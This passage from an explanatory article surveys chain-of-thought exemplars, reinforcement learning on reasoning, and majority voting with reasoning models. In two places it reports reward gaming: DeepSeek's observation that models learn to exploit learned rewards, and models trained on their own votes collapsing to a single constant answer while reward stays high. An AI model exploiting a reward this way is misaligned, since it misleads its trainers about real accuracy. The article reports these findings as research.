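One plausible reason is that a short solution in the prompt leads the model to write less than it otherwise would. Cheng and colleagues similarly suspected that Ministral 8B was copying the simplified reasoning in its examples.

Asking a model to think step by step has also lost much of its value. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 2*, asked each GPQA Diamond question 25 times per prompt. The request raised the accuracy of two OpenAI reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, by about three points each and lowered that of Gemini 2.5 Flash by about three. It also made these models take 20 to 80% longer to respond. For non-reasoning models, the request still raised average accuracy, but it made some of them miss questions they otherwise answered correctly.

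### What developers advise in 2026

Leading developers still often recommend examples, but mostly for purposes other than teaching a model to reason. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, recommends a few varied examples as one of the most reliable ways to control format, tone and structure. For reasoning, Anthropic writes that a general request such as "think thoroughly" often works better than a step-by-step plan written by a person. Worked examples can still influence how Claude approaches similar problems, and Anthropic suggests including the problem, the method and the expected answer. An older Anthropic page recommended examples more strongly, with the rule "More examples = better performance".

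OpenAI's advice has changed with its models. Its guide *Reasoning best practices*, written for models such as o3 and o4-mini, recommends starting without examples and adding some only if the output has complex requirements. It also says that "think step by step" is unnecessary for these models and can sometimes hurt. *Using GPT-5.5* tells developers to describe the result they want and leave out the steps unless the exact path matters. *Using GPT-5.6* recommends removing repeated examples but keeping those that "encode a product requirement or correct a measured gap".

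In a sample of internal tests on coding agents, OpenAI found that leaner prompts raised scores by roughly 10 to 15% and used 41 to 66% fewer tokens. The changes covered instructions and tool descriptions as well as examples, so removing the examples may have contributed little to the difference. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* contains many sample instructions but no advice about giving solved examples. OpenAI's general guide, *Prompt engineering*, still has a section on them, with a sample prompt that labels product reviews as positive, neutral or negative without any reasoning.

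Google's *Prompt design strategies* appears to give the opposite advice. It recommends always including examples and warns that prompts without them are likely to be less effective. The page is undated, so this may not reflect tests on current Gemini models. Its examples also serve a different purpose from those of 2022. In one prompt, the model has to choose the better of two explanations of snow, and two solved examples in which the shorter explanation is chosen lead it to do the same. A model can't deduce that preference from the question, however well it reasons. Google Cloud's *Include few-shot examples* uses an example to show how to turn a product description into structured data.

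### Tasks on which exemplars still help

Studies from 2026 support the use of exemplars for unusual formats and conventions. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) tested 500 questions on civil time, the time of everyday clocks and calendars. Gemma 2 9B got 12.0% exactly right without exemplars, 36.8% with two of the same type as the question, and 41.4% with eight. Some of the gain came from better formatting. For example, one Llama model failed to produce usable answers without exemplars but scored 42.2% with eight. Many well-formatted answers were still wrong. More exemplars did not always help either, as going from four to eight raised Phi-4 from 41.0% to 46.4% but left Mistral at about 36%.

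Judging a text's reading level also depends on a convention, because someone has to decide where one level ends and the next begins. *Assessing Readability with LLMs* (2026) measured how well models ranked texts by difficulty, using a correlation where 1 means a perfect order. One example per level raised the correlation by 0.080 for models that answered directly and by 0.063 when the prompt asked for reasoning, but by only 0.016 for models using their built-in reasoning.

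Further examples did not improve the average ranking, but they kept improving accuracy at naming the exact level. This would be expected if a model can tell by itself which of two texts is harder but needs examples to learn where the levels begin. With more examples, the correlation fell from 0.797 to 0.751 on the collection with the longest documents but rose from 0.553 to 0.642 on the one with the shortest.

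Examples can also help strong models use an arrangement that exists only in the prompt. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) links fruit names in a graph and asks which one lies two steps to the right. With reasoning turned off, GPT-6.1 Terra exceeded 80% accuracy when given 32 solved examples. The other two closed models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus, also benefited. All three were limited to 16 output tokens, so the test doesn't show whether they would need the examples if they could reason first.

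Exemplars do not necessarily teach a model a skill it lacks. *LittleLearner* (2026) tested this with a 5-billion-parameter model whose training material was limited to what children learn up to fifth grade. The researchers wrote step-by-step solutions to new problems for each part of the school curriculum and used them as exemplars. The model's responses became more like the exemplars, for instance shorter. Accuracy rose modestly on material up to fifth grade but did not rise on later material.

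This is better evidence than the 2022 experiments with corrupted exemplars for the view that an exemplar prompts the model to use a skill it already has, because here the researchers knew what the model had not learned. But the study used only one small model and three problems per topic, and a larger model might learn a new method from its prompt.

### Moving the reasoning into training

A model that writes out reasoning steps without examples in the prompt learned to do so in training. It learns partly from ordinary training text, which contains many worked solutions that people wrote for other purposes. Developers can then fine-tune the model on solutions written or selected for training, as Cobbe and colleagues did with GSM8K in 2021. Reasoning-trained models add reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and training makes successful attempts more likely.

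*DeepSeek-R1* describes an unusually pure version, a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek started from a base model and skipped fine-tuning on reasoning examples, on the hypothesis that human solutions might limit what the model discovers. The training repeats four steps:

1. The program gives the model a question and asks it to write its reasoning, then its answer. The prompt contains no solved examples.
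2. The model samples 16 responses.
3. Fixed rules score each response for a correct final answer and for the required format. A program compares a mathematical answer with the known one, and runs computer code on test cases.
4. The program compares the 16 scores and adjusts the model's parameters to favor the better responses.

For the last step, each response i with reward rᵢ gets an advantage:

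Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Suppose four of the 16 responses are correct and earn 1, the other twelve earn 0, and all have the right format. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct response gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the four correct responses more likely and the twelve wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, there is no difference to learn from, so the method needs questions that the model can already solve sometimes.

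During training, R1-Zero's average accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew much longer, and it began to go back and check its own steps, although nobody had shown it how in this stage. DeepSeek used 32 questions per update for 10,400 updates, or 1.6 passes through the data. That implies about 208,000 different questions and 5.3 million sampled responses. Instead of writing out reasoning steps, people now collected questions with reliable answers.

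R1-Zero's chains of thought were hard to read, however, and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the released model, DeepSeek-R1, the company first fine-tuned on thousands of curated examples of long, conversational reasoning. These examples served largely to set a style, much as exemplars do in a prompt. The company then repeated the reinforcement learning with an added reward for staying in one language, which made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance. Finally, it fine-tuned the model again on selected responses and ran a second stage of reinforcement learning.

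### Voted answers as training labels

Correct answers also take work to produce, and nobody may know the answer to a new question. A vote among the model's sampled answers can supply a substitute. Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022) did this with PaLM 540B in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, months after the self-consistency paper. Without using the known answers to the training questions, they sampled 32 reasoning paths for each, took the most frequent answer as the label, and fine-tuned the model on the paths that reached it.

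On GSM8K, this training raised accuracy from 56.5% to 73.5% with one greedy chain and from 74.4% to 82.1% with a vote. A single chain from the trained model was almost as accurate as a vote had been before training, so training had moved much of the benefit of voting into the model's parameters. The method still depended on hand-written examples, because the prompts that produced the training paths contained them.

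Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) combined the vote with reinforcement learning in *TTRL*, short for test-time reinforcement learning. The model trains on the test questions themselves, without their answers. For each question, the program samples m responses with answers a₁, …, aₘ, finds the most frequent answer â, and rewards each response as follows:

rᵢ = 1 if aᵢ = â, and 0 otherwise

This reward works like DeepSeek's accuracy reward, but it checks each answer against the vote instead of a known answer. Training with it roughly tripled Qwen2.5-Math-7B's single-sample accuracy on AIME 2024, to about 40%. The trained model also did better than a vote among samples from the original model.

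That last result is possible because the model uses the same parameters for every question. Training on questions where the vote is right can improve its reasoning on others, whose most common answers may then change from wrong to right. By contrast, strengthening the most common answer to each question separately could at best match the original vote. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had also already been trained on a lot of mathematics, so it had many relevant skills to strengthen.

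Zuo and colleagues argue that wrong labels do less damage than one might expect. Suppose that four of 16 responses give 40, two give the correct answer, 25, and the other ten all give different wrong answers. The vote picks 40, but those ten get no reward, just as they would with an answer key, so ten of the 16 rewards are correct. This is only partly reassuring, because the four responses that earn a reward are all wrong and training still pushes the model toward 40.

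The average reward for a question equals the agreement, the share of responses that match the vote. The model can therefore raise its reward by becoming more consistent without becoming more accurate, and it would get the highest possible reward by answering "1" to every question.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) observed this failure in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* At first, training on voted answers improved accuracy about as fast as training on correct ones. After enough training, accuracy suddenly collapsed while the reward stayed high, because the model had learned to give the same answer whatever the question. Under a formula like DeepSeek's, nothing then corrects the model, since all the responses get the same reward and none has an advantage over the others.

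Shafayat and colleagues delayed or avoided the collapse by stopping early, by training on easier questions, or by taking the labels from a fixed earlier version of the model. Fixed labels help because the model can no longer change them by changing its own answers. But deciding when to stop requires some measure of real accuracy, such as a small set of questions with known answers.

### What people still have to supply

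These methods reduce different kinds of human work, which the table separates into writing the reasoning, providing the correct answers and deciding what counts as correct.

| Method | Reasoning written or curated for it | Correct answers | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompting (2022) | About eight solved problems | Only those in the exemplars | The user judges the answer |
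| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | None | An answer or a set of tests for every training question | People write the matching rules and choose the tests |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Thousands of curated examples | As for R1-Zero on reasoning questions | As for R1-Zero, plus standards for helpfulness and safety |
| Fine-tuning on voted answers (Huang and colleagues) | A few exemplars | None for the training questions | People decide which answers match |
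| Reinforcement learning on voted answers (Zuo and colleagues) | None | None | People decide which answers match |

The table leaves out the text the base models had already trained on, so "none" does not mean that a model learned to reason without human writing. It also leaves out the known answers researchers use to test whether the training worked.

In mathematics, simple matching rules can determine whether most answers are correct. For open-ended requests, DeepSeek trained one reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses that another model had compared, and a second on 106,000 responses labeled safe or unsafe under written guidelines. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, a model can learn to exploit rewards of this kind during long training. DeepSeek therefore didn't use them for reasoning tasks, and used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second stage.

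## Voting with models trained to reason (2024 to 2026)

Voting takes more compute with a reasoning-trained model, because each path may run to thousands of tokens. A single path is also often right, which leaves fewer errors for voting to correct. The companies that introduced the first such models still published voted scores alongside single-sample scores.

### Early gains on competition problems

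OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced o1, reports accuracy with one sample and with a vote over 64 samples. *DeepSeek-R1* reports both measures for smaller models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on 800,000 samples produced with R1. The table shows results on AIME 2024.

| Model | One sample | Vote over 64 | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% | 5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.0% | 26.7% | 13% |
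| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% | 22% |
| Llama 8B, trained on R1's responses | 50.4% | 80.0% | 60% |
| Qwen 7B, trained on R1's responses | 55.5% | 83.3% | 62% |
| Qwen 32B, trained on R1's responses | 72.6% | 83.3% | 39% |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% | 35% |

Small models that solved about half of the problems with one sample gained the most from voting. Qwen 7B started 19 points behind o1 and caught up with it through voting. Three models scored 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 problems.

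Voting raised R1's own score from 79.8% to 86.7%, or 26 of the 30 problems. At least one of the 64 samples was right on 27 problems, so picking a correct sample whenever there was one would have solved only one more. OpenAI reached 93% with o1 by drawing 1,000 samples and ranking them with a learned scoring function. Because OpenAI used both more samples and a different way of choosing among them, the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

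On the four-option questions of GPQA Diamond, voting raised o1's accuracy only from 77.3% to 78.0%, while GPT-4o gained 5.5 points. On the biology questions, o1 fell from 69.2% to 68.4%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

*DeepSeek-R1* argues that voting can't replace long reasoning because independent samples don't build on one another. On problems from 2024 math competitions, GPT-4o solved 24.7% with an average of 711 tokens, while R1 solved 61.8% with 8,793. Voting over 16 GPT-4o samples barely improved its score, even though together they used about 11,400 tokens, more than an average R1 path. However, R1 and GPT-4o differ in much more than the length of their reasoning.

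*Reasoning Cache* (2026) compares longer reasoning with voting more directly, using a method in which a model alternates between reasoning and summarizing. Continuing for longer used computation better than a vote over 16 parallel samples, although a vote could still improve the result. However, *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) found that voting beat repeated revision of an answer for both reasoning and non-reasoning models. The researchers ran the revision methods only once because of their cost, so those scores are noisy.

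### The same model with reasoning on and off

Althoubi's test of weighted votes used eight models, including Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B, each with its thinking mode on and off. Each model answered every question eight times. The two versions of each Qwen3 model had the same parameters, prompt and sampling settings, so any difference between them comes from the written reasoning.

Althoubi measured how often a model repeats its mistakes. The collision index of a question is the chance that two of its wrong answers, picked at random, are the same. If n samples are wrong and nₐ of them give the wrong answer a, then

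C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

Suppose that two of eight paths for the bicycle question give the correct answer, 25, while four give 40, one gives 45 and one gives 35. The index for the six wrong answers is (4 × 3) / (6 × 5) = 12/30 = 0.4, since answers that occur only once add nothing to the numerator. The vote returns 40. If all six wrong answers had differed, the index would have been 0, and 25 would have won with two votes.

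The next table shows the average index without and with thinking. AMC is an easier contest than AIME.

| Benchmark | Qwen3 8B, off → on | Qwen3 32B, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (500 problems) | 0.38 → 0.51 | 0.30 → 0.49 |
| AIME | 0.14 → 0.26 | 0.10 → 0.19 |
| AMC | 0.22 → 0.25 | 0.16 → 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.65 → 0.77 | 0.61 → 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 → 0.75 | 0.59 → 0.77 |

The index rose in all ten comparisons. If thinking made no difference and the comparisons were independent, that would happen about once in a thousand times. But the comparisons use the same questions and two sizes of one model, so the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests.

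Models also make fewer errors when thinking, so the two averages cover different questions. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only questions where both modes gave at least two wrong answers. The index still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough questions, and the median rise was 0.124, close to the original 0.133.

One plausible reason is that a model with time to check its work catches random slips, such as a miscopied number, but not misunderstandings that recur in every path. Mistakes in the answer key could also contribute. If the key is wrong and a model gives the right answer eight times, the index counts eight identical errors, and a more accurate mode would produce such cases more often. This could matter on the MATH problems, where only about 20 questions entered the matched comparison for each model size, but it would matter less on GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro,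 which contributed between 47 and 94 questions.

Althoubi also counts the different answers each mode produced. On the MATH problems, Qwen3 8B gave 339 different answers with thinking and 522 without. The lower count is poor evidence that errors became more alike, because a model that makes fewer errors will give fewer different wrong answers anyway.

If a model repeats its mistakes more often, voting should help it less. At first sight it did. On the MATH problems, a vote over eight samples added 1.1 points on average for the four reasoning models in the study and 3.5 points for the other four. But the reasoning models had only about four or five points left to gain. Althoubi therefore divides the gain by the room for improvement, where A₁ is the accuracy with one sample and A₈ the accuracy with a vote over eight:

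share of the possible gain = (A₈ − A₁) / (1 − A₁)

With thinking, Qwen3 8B rose from 94.8% to 96.4% after voting, a gain of 1.6 points out of a possible 5.2, or 31%. Without thinking, it rose from 84.4% to 89.4%, or 32% of the possible gain. For Qwen3 32B, the shares were 29% with thinking and 30% without. Averaged over all eight models, the reasoning and non-reasoning groups each achieved about a quarter of the possible gain. On the other four benchmarks combined, the reasoning models achieved a larger share, 16% compared with 9%.

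Repeated errors do so little harm because they can decide a vote only when few samples are right. Althoubi puts a question in the "danger zone" if at most three of its eight samples are right. Thinking reduced the average share of such questions from 36.9% to 13.6%. For Qwen3 8B on AIME, the share fell from 79.8% to 17.0%. Outside the zone, voting almost never produced a wrong answer from mostly right samples.

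Inside the zone, the results show signs of the expected harm. When one to three samples were right, Qwen3 8B's vote was right 6.7% of the time with thinking and 13.0% without, and Qwen3 32B's was right 14.9% and 20.1% of the time. The study has too few such questions to be conclusive, because reasoning models rarely get only one to three samples right. The zone also includes questions with no right samples, which voting cannot get right, so its shrinking mostly reflects a better model.

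The table gives accuracy on the MATH problems and the approximate number of output tokens per problem. The token count for a vote is calculated as eight times the average for one sample.

| Method | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| No thinking, vote over eight | 89.4%, 9,600 tokens | 89.8%, 7,000 tokens |
| Thinking, one path | 94.8%, 5,300 tokens | 95.8%, 4,400 tokens |
| Thinking, vote over eight | 96.4%, 42,000 tokens | 97.0%, 35,000 tokens |

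One long path used less output and was more accurate than a vote over eight short ones. Voting over long paths raised accuracy by another 1.2 to 1.6 points but took eight times the output. On problems like these, it makes sense to turn thinking on first and add voting only if the remaining errors are serious enough to justify the extra output.

Agreement also predicted correctness slightly less well with thinking on. For Qwen3 8B on the MATH problems, a right answer had higher agreement than a wrong one about 92% of the time with thinking and 95% without. On the other benchmarks, the figures were 81% with thinking and 87% without. Qwen3 32B showed the same pattern, but the pattern disappeared when Althoubi compared reasoning models with different non-reasoning models.

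### Overriding the vote

When the majority answer appears wrong, a program can choose another of the sampled answers or look for a new one. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, tested both options on 150 questions from recent math competitions, using three open reasoning models: an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 (R1-8B), gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B.

Across the three models, a vote over 16 samples was right in 78.4% of cases, and at least one sample was right in 87.7%. When the vote was wrong, the right answer appeared among the 16 samples 43% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 32% to 56%. By this estimate, more than half of the wrong votes could not have been corrected by choosing a different answer from the samples. Choosing was also unreliable in a side experiment, where the larger gpt-oss-120b picked from R1-8B's five leading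 answers. This raised accuracy by 4.9 points on the test questions but lowered it by 1.1 points on the development questions.

To find new answers, Ma and Zhang collected eight more responses and replaced the voted answer only if enough of them agreed on a different one. The responses came from one of three sources: more reasoning by the same model, the output of Python programs the model wrote, or reasoning by a second model. In the paper's example, the vote on an AIME question gives 9, but seven of the eight programs print 83, so a rule that requires six matching answers changes the result to 83.

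The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for each level of agreement that the rule might require.

| Source of the eight responses | 5 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, more reasoning | +0.7 | +0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Same model, executed programs | +2.1 | +2.6 | +2.5 | +1.7 |
| A more accurate model | +8.6 | +5.0 | +3.2 | +0.3 |
| A less accurate model | −1.2 | −0.7 | +0.2 | +0.5 |

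More reasoning by the same model rarely changed the answer, as expected from further samples with the same probabilities. When the vote was wrong, five or more of the new responses repeated the wrong answer 31% of the time and agreed on a different answer less than 5% of the time. In most cases, the new responses split.

Programs did better. When the rule required five matching answers, they corrected 2.8 errors per 100 cases and introduced 0.7. When it required all six answers to match, they corrected 2.6 and introduced none. That is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the rule is safe, because the programs changed the vote on only eight different questions. In two-thirds of the cases where the vote was wrong, full agreement was impossible because at least one program gave no usable answer.

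Ma and Zhang tested whether running the programs mattered by asking gpt-oss-20b to predict their output instead. Under an earlier version of the rule, the predictions never changed a vote, while the real outputs raised accuracy by 3.3 points. That gain came from only five questions, but it fits the earlier finding by Sprague and colleagues that an interpreter usually carries out a plan better than the model that wrote it.

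Adding a more accurate second model gave the largest gains, but these should be compared with using that model alone. A vote over 16 samples from R1-8B scored 69.6%, which rose to 83.6% when at least five of eight responses from Qwen3-30B could override it. A vote over the same eight Qwen3-30B responses scored 84.0%, so the R1-8B samples added computation without improving accuracy. The best combination let Qwen3-30B override gpt-oss-20b and scored 86.0%. Qwen3-30B's own 16-sample vote scored 84.2%, and the difference could be due to chance.

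With a less accurate second model, new errors outnumbered corrections at the two lower thresholds. None of these changes was clearly different from zero. Requiring more matching answers mainly made overrides rarer and didn't consistently make them more reliable. With the more accurate second models, 84% of overrides corrected an error when the rule required seven matching answers, but only 54% did when it required eight, and the 54% is based on five questions.

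### Voting and the faithfulness of the reasoning

Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, by Deep Mehta, used 100 GSM8K problems to test whether voting improves faithfulness as well as accuracy.

For each sampled path, Mehta asked the model the same question again and told it to give only the number. If this direct answer matched the path's answer, the path scored 0, because the reasoning may have been unnecessary. If the answers differed, the path scored 1 and counted as faithful. The table gives the average scores.

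| Model | 1 sample | 5 samples | 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.540 | 0.510 | 0.499 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.270 | 0.891 | 0.661 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 0.440 | 0.476 | 0.541 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.260 | 0.212 | 0.217 |

Mehta concludes that the effect depends on the model, and suggests that Claude overthinks and doubts correct answers when it has to produce several paths. But the model generates each path independently, so the number of paths can't affect any of them. Since Mehta scored the paths one by one, the expected average is the same for one, five or 20 samples. A jump from 0.270 to 0.891 must have another cause, such as failed requests or a change in the setup.

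The accuracy figures suggest problems of this kind. Claude's reported 74.3% is impossible on 100 questions unless some results are missing. The single-sample scores of 78% for both GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 are also surprisingly low, since leading models had passed 90% on the same test by 2025. When the grading program found no standard answer phrase, it took the last number in the response, a rule that had already marked correct answers wrong in the tests by Cheng and colleagues. A misread answer would usually differ from the direct answer, so it would raise the faithfulness score.

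Even with perfect data, the score would measure how often the steps change the answer, rather than how faithful the steps are. If a model could add 48 and 24 without writing any steps, a path that reaches 72 scores 0, even if the model did use the steps to get there. A path scores 1 when the model would have answered correctly without steps but a mistake in them changed its answer. The study therefore provides no evidence that voting makes reasoning more or less faithful. A better experiment would use a sounder measure and compare the paths that reach the winning answer with those that do not.

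Users of some reasoning models can't inspect the paths. For o1, OpenAI decided to show a summary written by the model instead of the raw chain of thought.

### Parallel sampling in benchmark reports and products

A benchmark score obtained by voting can mislead users about the accuracy to expect, because a single question gets single-sample accuracy unless the product itself combines several attempts. In the o1 announcement, OpenAI distinguished the two by drawing single-sample scores as solid bars and 64-sample votes as shaded extensions.

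For programming contests, OpenAI used parallel samples without a vote. It tested a version of o1 with extra programming training on the six problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, under the human contestants' limits of ten hours and 50 submissions per problem. The system wrote many candidate programs and used test cases and a learned scoring function to choose which to submit. It scored 213 points, while random choice would have scored 156 on average. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362 points, above the gold-medal threshold, by relying on the contest's grader instead of its own selection to find the correct programs.

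OpenAI sells a more expensive version of GPT-5.5 that "uses more compute to think harder", according to its reference page, *GPT-5.5 Pro*. Some requests take several minutes, and the model costs $30 per million input tokens and $180 per million output tokens. WaveSpeedAI, which resells access to the model, attributes its accuracy to parallel test-time compute, meaning several attempts made at once. A reseller's description is weak evidence of how the model works, and parallel attempts need not end in a vote.

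At that price, a response with 20,000 output tokens costs $3.60, and a vote over 16 such responses costs $57.60. If the model does combine several attempts before it answers, its responses to the same question will probably differ less, and a further vote by the user would remove fewer errors.
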